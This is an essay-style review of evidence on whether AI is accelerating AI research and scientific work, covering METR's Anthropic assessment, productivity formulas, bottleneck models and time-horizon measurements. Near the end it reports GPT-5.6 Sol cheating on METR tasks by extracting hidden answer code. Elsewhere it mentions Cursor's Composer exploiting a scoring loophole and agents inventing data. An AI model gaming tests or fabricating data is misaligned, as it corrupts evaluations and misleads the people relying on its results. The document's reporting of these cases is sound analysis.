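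output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β was one half, and AI did not help with the rest of their work, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive.

Amdahl's law would cap the gain at a factor of 2, because half the work did not speed up. Kwa's formula gives a higher figure because it treats extra code as a partial substitute for other work. A researcher might test ten versions of a method instead of spending a day working out which is best. Kwa argues that some of this substitution must be happening, because researchers who needed code and other work in fixed proportions would have had no use for so much more code.

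But some of the new code may be padding. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the same formula gives 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a program at METR that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

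Surveys that ask researchers how much AI helps them are no more reliable. In the same trial, programmers took 19% longer on tasks with AI but thought it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025 that are long out of date, and METR (2026) thought programmers were probably getting more of a speed-up a year later. The programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

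Another difficulty with surveys is that AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value. A researcher might use AI to make 20 charts in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, when perhaps only three were worth making. METR (2026) therefore asks people about speed and value separately.

A proper experiment would randomly assign some researchers to work without AI, but by 2026 many programmers were unwilling to. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on November 30, 2026, avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model extra training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times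 as fast.

That figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps researchers compared with working alone. It also comes from a single task with an unusually clear score, the running time of a program. The same researchers might gain far less when choosing what to study next.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on step 2 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

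METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers well-defined tasks.

The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to believe that its models made one jump and otherwise improved at a steady pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone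 who saw only the public models could argue this.

METR is less certain about the cause. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI added about 0.7 times the old rate (0.8 × 0.9) to a rate that would otherwise have been about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

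There was no control group, which would have required a second Anthropic doing the same research without AI. A new training method can also speed up progress, whether people or AI systems invent it. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability and linked the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the reasons for the 80% figure. METR was still able to disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. The removed evidence may not be decisive, since METR describes much of it as open to several interpretations.

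By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

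This is good evidence that step 2 does not follow automatically from step 1. But in an interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than an index, though the situation may have changed since October.

### What experiments, computing power and judgement limit

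Most ideas for improving a model don't work, and researchers usually have to train something to find out which ones do. A laboratory might have enough chips to run 100 experiments a month, of which 5 lead to an improvement. If agents prepare 1,000 experiments instead of 100, the laboratory can still run only 100 and finds about 5 improvements. It would find about 10 if the agents halved the computation each experiment needs, so that it could run 200, or if better judgement raised the success rate from 5% to 10%.

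Experiments also take time. Researchers try most ideas on small models first, but some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and a full training run can take months. Agents can shorten the wait by spotting a failing run early, and OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring. But agents can't quickly find out how a model will behave after months of training.

OpenAI found that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. It did not attribute the increase entirely to agents, because available computing power had also grown. It expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

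On August 7 OpenAI imposed security restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall, which shows that researchers had other uses ready for those chips.

In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would find it harder to lose a given share of their computing power than the same share of their staff.

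Kwa quotes a rough formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt for combining the two inputs:

research speed = (labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With 2.83 times as much effective labour and the same chips, research would go 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. A laboratory would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its research speed through labour alone. Tripling the computing power, which Kwa gives as the current yearly growth, would make research about 1.6 times as fast even if AI did none of the work.

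The formula has no separate term for judgement, which determines how well a laboratory uses both inputs. Poor judgement also creates work for other people. According to The Rundown AI, when OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A mathematician can find such an error by reading, but it might take a week of expensive experiments to disprove a mistaken claim about a training method.

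According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need that analysis most to judge how long the acceleration can last.

### When progress feeds on itself

According to the feedback argument, a laboratory that becomes twice as fast will keep getting faster rather than stay at that speed. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement speeds up later research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

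In the following example, the first round of improvement takes 12 months and every round makes research 1.5 times as fast. The rows differ in how much more work each round needs than the one before.

| Work needed for each new round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
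| 1.8 times as much | 12 months | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 |

AI helps equally in all three cases, but progress speeds up only in the first. Google DeepMind's two statements could both be true in the case shown in the middle row. AI may contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, because its help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to infer from METR's figure how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The reasoning goes as follows:

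1. Models improve because developers use more computing power to train them and because methods get better. AI research speeds up only the second. If both had contributed equally, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't grow any faster than before, a threefold gain in methods needs 3² = 9 times the labour, and a twofold gain needs 4 times.
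3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the laboratory needs even more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's guess is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to this. The match is weak support, because METR's own trial showed how wrong such reports can be. Kwa estimated a speed-up of 2.5 times for the second quarter, counting only the effect of coding agents. The models have improved since then, but the assumptions probably explain more of such a large gap than a few months of progress does.

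Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that the top row of the table is correct. One year of faster progress fits that row, but it also fits a single jump followed by a steady pace. A second year of data would help to distinguish the two, if AI's contribution could be separated from the growth in computing power.

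### Step 3: the gains reach other fields

Nearly all the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. The pace of Anthropic's index would also double if mathematics and coding improved three times as fast as before and other skills did not speed up. Benchmarks mostly consist of self-contained tasks that are easy to check, as Understanding AI points out, but many human jobs are neither self-contained nor easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that even abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

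An automated researcher would have the same difficulty. To improve a model, it tries a change, tests the result and keeps the change if the score rises. If one change raises a coding score by three points and another makes the model much better at calming an angry customer, an agent with only the coding test will keep the first and discard the second. Running this process ten times as fast would make the model much better at coding but no better at calming customers. It could also find loopholes in the score sooner, like the one Cursor's Composer found when it learned to send broken commands.

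Some improvements to AI systems would help in many fields without anyone having to measure the effect in each field. The best example is a method for learning from less data. With a method five times as efficient, a model could learn a skill from 200 examples instead of 1,000, whether the skill concerns a rare disease or a new tax rule. Another example would be reliable continual learning, which would let copies of a model learn a firm's habits on the job. Researchers can test both kinds of method on easily checked tasks and then use them elsewhere, though they would have to confirm that the benefit carries over.

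AI could also reduce the work needed to fix each weak area separately. Agents can already build a replica of a program, look for loopholes in a grader, and adjust the difficulty of tasks. They would still need an expert to explain what good work looks like in a field where nobody has written it down.

For some weaknesses, AI research can reduce how much practice a model needs but can't remove the need for it. Research inside a laboratory can't teach a model whom to call at Georgetown for an exception to the spending rules. Better methods could reduce how many phone calls it needs before it learns, but someone still has to let it make them. The same is true of working with patients in a clinical trial and with the chemist's ill-fitting parts.

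Claude Fable 5.2 offers some support for step 3. Anthropic released it during the period of apparent acceleration, and some of its biggest gains over Fable 5.1 were in controlling a simulated robot and reading charts. Controlling a simulated robot is not much use in AI research, though reading charts may be. But a computer can score both skills, so the gains fit the view that faster research mostly improves what is easy to measure.

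Clock reading gives a rough check on whether neglected weaknesses are disappearing faster. The best model trailed people by 76 percentage points in September 2025, 40 in Stanford HAI's data to March 2026, and 24 in September 2026. The gap shrank by about 47% in the first half-year and 40% in the second, which shows no sign of acceleration. The check is limited because the last clocks may be the hardest to read, and because the best clock reader in September came from OpenAI, while METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic. Even so, it is so easy to train models to read clocks that faster research should have been able to fix this weakness early.

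## Why one weak step can hold up a whole job

Misreading a dial does little harm by itself, but it can ruin a job that depends on the reading. Suppose an agent carries out a factory's daily boiler inspection in ten steps. It gets nine of them right 99% of the time, such as fetching the maintenance records and filing the report. The other step is reading a pressure gauge, which it gets right half the time. If every step has to succeed, the chance that the whole inspection is right is

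0.99⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.46

If the agent also read the gauge correctly 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole job would rise from 46% to about 90%. Cutting the error rate on each of the other nine steps from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it only to about 50%.

A weak step can therefore hide years of progress, as in this invented history:

| Year | Each of the nine other steps | Gauge reading | Whole inspection |
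|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 5% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 97% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 87% |

A manager who looked only at finished inspections would spend four years thinking the agent was useless and then be astonished when it succeeded, but an engineer who tested each step separately would have known by year 4 that only the gauge step still needed fixing.

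Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps fail independently. In the 46% example this hardly matters. The share of correct inspections would be 41% if no two failures fell on the same day, and 50% if the other steps failed only on days when the gauge reading was also wrong. The assumption matters more when many steps are unreliable. On OSWorld 2.0, the test of long computer tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77.9% of checkpoints on average and completed 41.7% of tasks. With ten checkpoints per task and independent failures, it would have completed only 8%. So unless the tasks have only three or four checkpoints, the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, and multiplication underestimates the chance of completing the others.

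### Retries and human help

The agent also gets only one try at each step in this calculation. If the agent could recognise a good reading, three tries at the gauge would raise the success rate of the whole inspection from 46% to 80%.

The simplest remedy is for a person to read the gauge. If the person is right 99% of the time, the inspection succeeds 90% of the time, just as it would if engineers had repaired the agent. If each step used to take a person six minutes, the inspection now needs six minutes of human work instead of an hour, so one inspector can cover ten boilers in the time that one used to take. The factory still needs inspectors because of the weak step, but it saves most of their time.

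This works only if somebody knows which step is weak. It also makes the inspector the bottleneck, because one person can read at most ten gauges an hour, no matter how fast the agent gets.

### O-rings and weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described products that one bad component can spoil. He named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to jobs. In its model, the value of a worker's output depends on the quality of every task, multiplied together, and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains this "focus effect" for general readers.

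Take a job with four tasks, each of which the worker does at a quality of 1. A machine takes over one task and does it worse, at 0.6. The worker now has a third more time for each of the other three, and the model assumes that their quality also rises by a third. Output becomes

0.6 × (4/3)³ ≈ 1.42

The product is 42% better even though the machine is worse than the worker at its task. Any machine with a quality above 0.42 would improve the product. With a machine of quality 0.3, output would fall to 0.71, so the firm should leave the task to the worker.

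This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect partial automation to raise some people's pay, since their time goes to the tasks that still limit the product. But the result depends on quality rising along with the time spent on a task. A consultant might give much better advice after spending a third more time with a client, while an inspector who checks a gauge for eight minutes instead of six will probably read the same number.

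How tightly a scarce task limits the whole depends on how easily other work can replace it. Charles Jones, an economist who has written about weak links in economies, studied this for AI and economic growth with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2017. They concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. A simple version of their formula, with two equally important kinds of work, is

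Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, A is the amount of work that machines have made cheap, and B is the amount of scarce work. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, A and B are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without more wheels. If σ is large, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = √(A × B).

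Suppose that A and B both start at 1, and machines then increase A while B stays the same. Output grows by these factors:

| σ | 10 times as much A | 100 times as much A | Unlimited A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, speeding up only some of the work can raise output only up to a ceiling. At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is twice the original output, the same as Amdahl's law gives when half the work speeds up. Kwa's estimate of how much code speeds up research used a σ of 1, which has no ceiling. Assuming a σ of 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises the ceiling eightfold, and a forecaster can't tell which value is right from a list of the tasks in a job.

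### Mollick's reverse salients

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, argues in *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog One Useful Thing, that AI progress can come in sudden jumps. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the single technical or social problem that often stalled progress in electrical systems. In Mollick's view, AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back, and fixing it can make many uses practical at once.

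His main example is slide presentations. For more than a year, models had been able to read a document and decide what each slide should say, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results looked dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw readable text, and Google's NotebookLM used it to make each slide as a single picture, in almost any style. This fixed the dull design but exposed another problem, because users couldn't edit the pictures.

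Mollick picked the slides as an example after they had succeeded. The memory settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 are a measured case of the same kind.

Mollick also describes a case where the remaining step is tiny. A team using GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, in two days. This would traditionally have taken about twelve work-years. The AI could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a human expert still had to deal with them. If that took two weeks per review, the twelve reviews would need about half a work-year of human time instead of twelve.

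Some bottlenecks don't depend on what AI can do. If AI finds ten times as many good drug candidates, regulators still have to read the applications. A better model might write a clearer application, but the agency would still have the same number of reviewers.

Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's opposing view that AI will improve so much that even its weakest abilities surpass people's. Unevenness would then stop mattering, just as it wouldn't matter if the boiler agent completed nine steps correctly 99.99% of the time and one 99% of the time. Mollick replies that some abilities, such as learning permanently from new tasks, may stay below human level for a long time.

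### What scientists use AI for

Scientific research is a good test of these ideas because it combines work that AI does well with work it can't do at all. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions, and the company also surveyed 528 researchers. OpenAI's study from the same month, in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists.

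Both studies found heavy use in a few activities. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis. Liao and colleagues found that reading and writing together made up more than half of the average scientist's messages.

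The small share of AI sessions spent on generating ideas is weak evidence that AI is bad at generating them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that researchers in Anthropic's survey considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, but it made up only 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions. In OpenAI's study, 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西. The two findings are compatible, because a scientist needed to send only three such messages during the study to be counted. A good idea may also take one conversation, while the analysis that follows takes fifty.

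Anthropic also compared how much researchers used AI for each task with a language model's rating of how well AI could in theory do it. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that the highest-rated fifth of tasks accounted for two to four times as much use as their share of research time would suggest. Researchers hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which includes most physical work. This pattern is what we would expect if researchers hand over the steps that AI does well and keep the rest. But the ratings are not test results, and the model may have rated some tasks highly because people already use AI for them.

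Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of requests. Among requests for the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. Part of the work left for humans is therefore checking, and the amount of checking grows as AI produces more.

### How much faster research becomes

Anthropic's study estimates total research speed with an economic model. If scientists used AI wherever it is already capable, it could take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a research project, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026). Radar Digital gives the resulting gains in output for three fields, along with a scenario in which AI does everything except physical work:

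| Field | With current AI, fully used | With all non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

The middle column is close to what simple arithmetic gives. If 27% of the hours are removed, each remaining hour produces 1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.4 times as much, and if 52% are removed, it produces 1 / 0.48 ≈ 2.1 times as much. So the estimated doubling in statistics, which nobody has observed, mostly restates the judgement that AI could do about half the work.

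The last column shows the weak link. Researchers in laboratory sciences such as chemistry spend about 40% of their time on physical work, which reduces a possible sixteenfold gain to a threefold or fourfold one. If that 40% stayed unchanged, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 2.5 times, so in the model, extra analysis presumably makes up for some laboratory work. The model does not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials, such as reagents, which would limit a chemist trying to run four times as many experiments on the same budget.

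OpenAI's study has no comparable estimate. According to 智东西, the scientists surveyed thought they worked about 1.9 times as efficiently with AI at the same quality, but nearly half had trouble checking its output. The survey also found that 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a question about an imaginary discovery that would take ten years without AI. Liao and colleagues themselves warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress in its own laboratory to lag behind measures such as the amount of code and the number of experiments.

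A survey at Google found signs that the bottleneck is already moving. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists reported that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 40-hour week, that is a speedup of about 1.2 times, far below 1.9. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent verifying output. A laboratory with such a backlog would gain more from another technician than from a model that produced hypotheses faster.

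The best evidence on finished work comes from a randomised trial. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers gave 400 social scientists two months of access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months, those with access had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers.

A bottleneck late in the process would produce this pattern, although six months is short for a social science paper, and the extra projects may yet lead to publications. The two groups also differed less than the design suggests, because many people in the control group used AI anyway. For example, 42% of those given access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. A trial with such a small difference in use could easily miss a real effect on papers.

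### Rearranging the work

The calculations so far keep the steps of a job fixed, but an employer can change who does what and how often anyone checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that gives AI several neighbouring steps at once and has a person check only the final result. If each attempt takes the person t minutes to request and check, and AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is

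t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

because the person repeats the request until everything is right.

Suppose a data scientist has to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and each attempt takes the data scientist 20 minutes to request and check. Fetching the data as a separate step takes 15 minutes by hand and an average of 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22 minutes with AI. But if AI is already doing the analysis and the report together, which takes about 25 minutes of the data scientist's time, having it fetch the data too raises the total only to about 27. The data scientist saves about 12 minutes by giving AI the data step, even though that step alone is quicker by hand, because one check now covers all three steps.

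The same model also produces sudden jumps. If AI fetched the right data only half the time, giving it that step would make the chain take 49 minutes, compared with 40 if the person fetched the data. At 60%, it would still be faster for the person to do it. Above about 62%, handing the step to AI becomes faster, which changes how the job is divided.

All of this assumes that a person can spot bad data by reading the finished report. Some agents in the 2025 comparison with human workers invented data. With agents like these, every unchecked step makes the final check slower or less reliable, so a firm may do better to keep the extra checkpoint.

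Demirer and colleagues looked for chains of consecutive steps done by AI, using data on American occupations combined with records of what people use Claude for. AI did neighbouring steps more often than expected by chance. Workers gave AI fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps were scattered through a job. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in occupations where it already did the steps on either side. These findings support the idea that the order of work matters, but they don't show that firms rearrange jobs to suit AI. A language model also supplied the order of the steps, which may differ from the order people follow.

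Some work is hard to rearrange. A lecturer prepares slides and examples in one block, which is easy to hand over to AI. A tutor does similar work between a student's questions, so they would have to make a new request to AI every few minutes. Reorganising also costs money before it brings any benefit, and Demirer and colleagues cite US Census data in which firms that adopted AI became less productive at first.

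Firms' incentives can make the change abrupt as well. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. A firm has little reason to spend that money while the worker's 19 other tasks still need a person, because it would have to keep paying the wage. Once only that task is left, the same investment replaces the whole job. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, who mainly do one task, than about management consultants, although AI can already help with far more of a consultant's work.

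Scientists can go further than firms by changing the problem itself. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Schwartz stopped trying to make Claude do the physics he had planned and looked for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude then connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were technically correct but of little scientific interest, so Schwartz brought in experts from those fields to steer the work towards questions they cared about. Once the problems suited Claude, the work was limited by the need for experts to judge what was worth calculating.

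## How fast performance is rising across domains, and what forecasters expect

An agent that can finish longer jobs alone needs a person to check and repair its work less often. METR's main measure of progress is a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes successfully half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

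### From task length to chance of success

METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from task length:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

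Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b is a slope. The logarithms count doublings, so with a two-hour horizon an eight-hour task is two doublings too long. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by exp(b). On METR's original software tasks the average slope was about 0.6, which divides the odds by 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then do as follows:

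| Length of task for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

An employer who can accept one failure in five can give this model tasks of up to 24 minutes. If only one failure in a hundred is acceptable, the limit drops to about half a minute, assuming the curve still holds for tasks that short. METR doesn't publish horizons for 99% success because measuring them would take many more tasks, and even a few broken tasks would distort the result.

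The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would not help a customer whose work resembles the tasks it always failed.

### METR's estimates

The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, except for the last, which Cotra (2026) gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

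| Model | Release | Horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

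From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Among models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days, growing about sevenfold a year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest estimates, using a larger set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, growing tenfold a year.

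### How firm the numbers are

METR's older task set became too easy during 2026. It had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures left, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of results, so the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours from that set are unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as a set runs out of hard tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less.

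The human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, including those outside software engineering, METR had timed people on only five. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated the effect on the time horizons. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon and leaves the ratio of this year's horizon to last year's the same.

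An error that changed with task length would distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, they would finish faster than ordinary professionals. Recent horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than METR's published figure. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates, rather than assumes, how difficulty for AI rises with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress that models made in 2023 and 2024 look greater than it was. It can't explain the growth since then,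 because the leading models are long past 30 minutes.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Cheating is a newer difficulty in measuring time horizons. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon was much longer if METR counted such runs as successes than if it counted them as failures.

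These problems are far too small to cancel out the growth from minutes to days, but they make it unwise to rely on any single horizon or to treat a change in doubling time from 4.3 to 3.6 months as proof that progress has sped up.

### Computer use, driving and video

The tasks in the older set mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. To see whether other work follows the same pattern, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks in July 2025. For most of them it had only a model's overall score and rough human times. It therefore assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score, which makes each result noisy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives these figures:

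| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or a website | 40 to 100 times shorter | about the same |
| Driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. Driving, for which METR used a different method, improved much more slowly. A system whose performance doubles every 20 months gets eight times better in five years, while one whose performance doubles every four months gets about 33,000 times better.

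A time horizon makes little sense for tasks that get only slightly harder as they get longer, such as answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. On that trend, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't show that it could do a 16-hour job. Answering a question about a long video often requires only a few moments of it, so more footage adds few steps. METR therefore left out benchmarks where the slope relating success to task length was usually below 0.25.

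Computer use was the only field with very short time horizons that METR could test, so it could not say whether weak areas generally catch up. It also expected benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tests that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. The benchmarks covered almost nothing from management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

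Newer scores allow a rough update for computer use. If the software horizon was about 100 minutes in early 2025 and the computer-use horizon was 50 times shorter, computer use started at about two minutes. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. With a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to a horizon of about 65 minutes. The computer-use horizon would then have doubled about five times, or once every three to four months.

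Computer use kept improving about as fast as software, as it had in METR's comparison, but it did not catch up. The 40-hour work week for software is still about 37 times as long as the 65 minutes for computer use. That ratio has hardly changed, but the difference has grown from under two hours to almost 39, so whether the gap has widened depends on how one measures it, as with the bridge in Gans's model.

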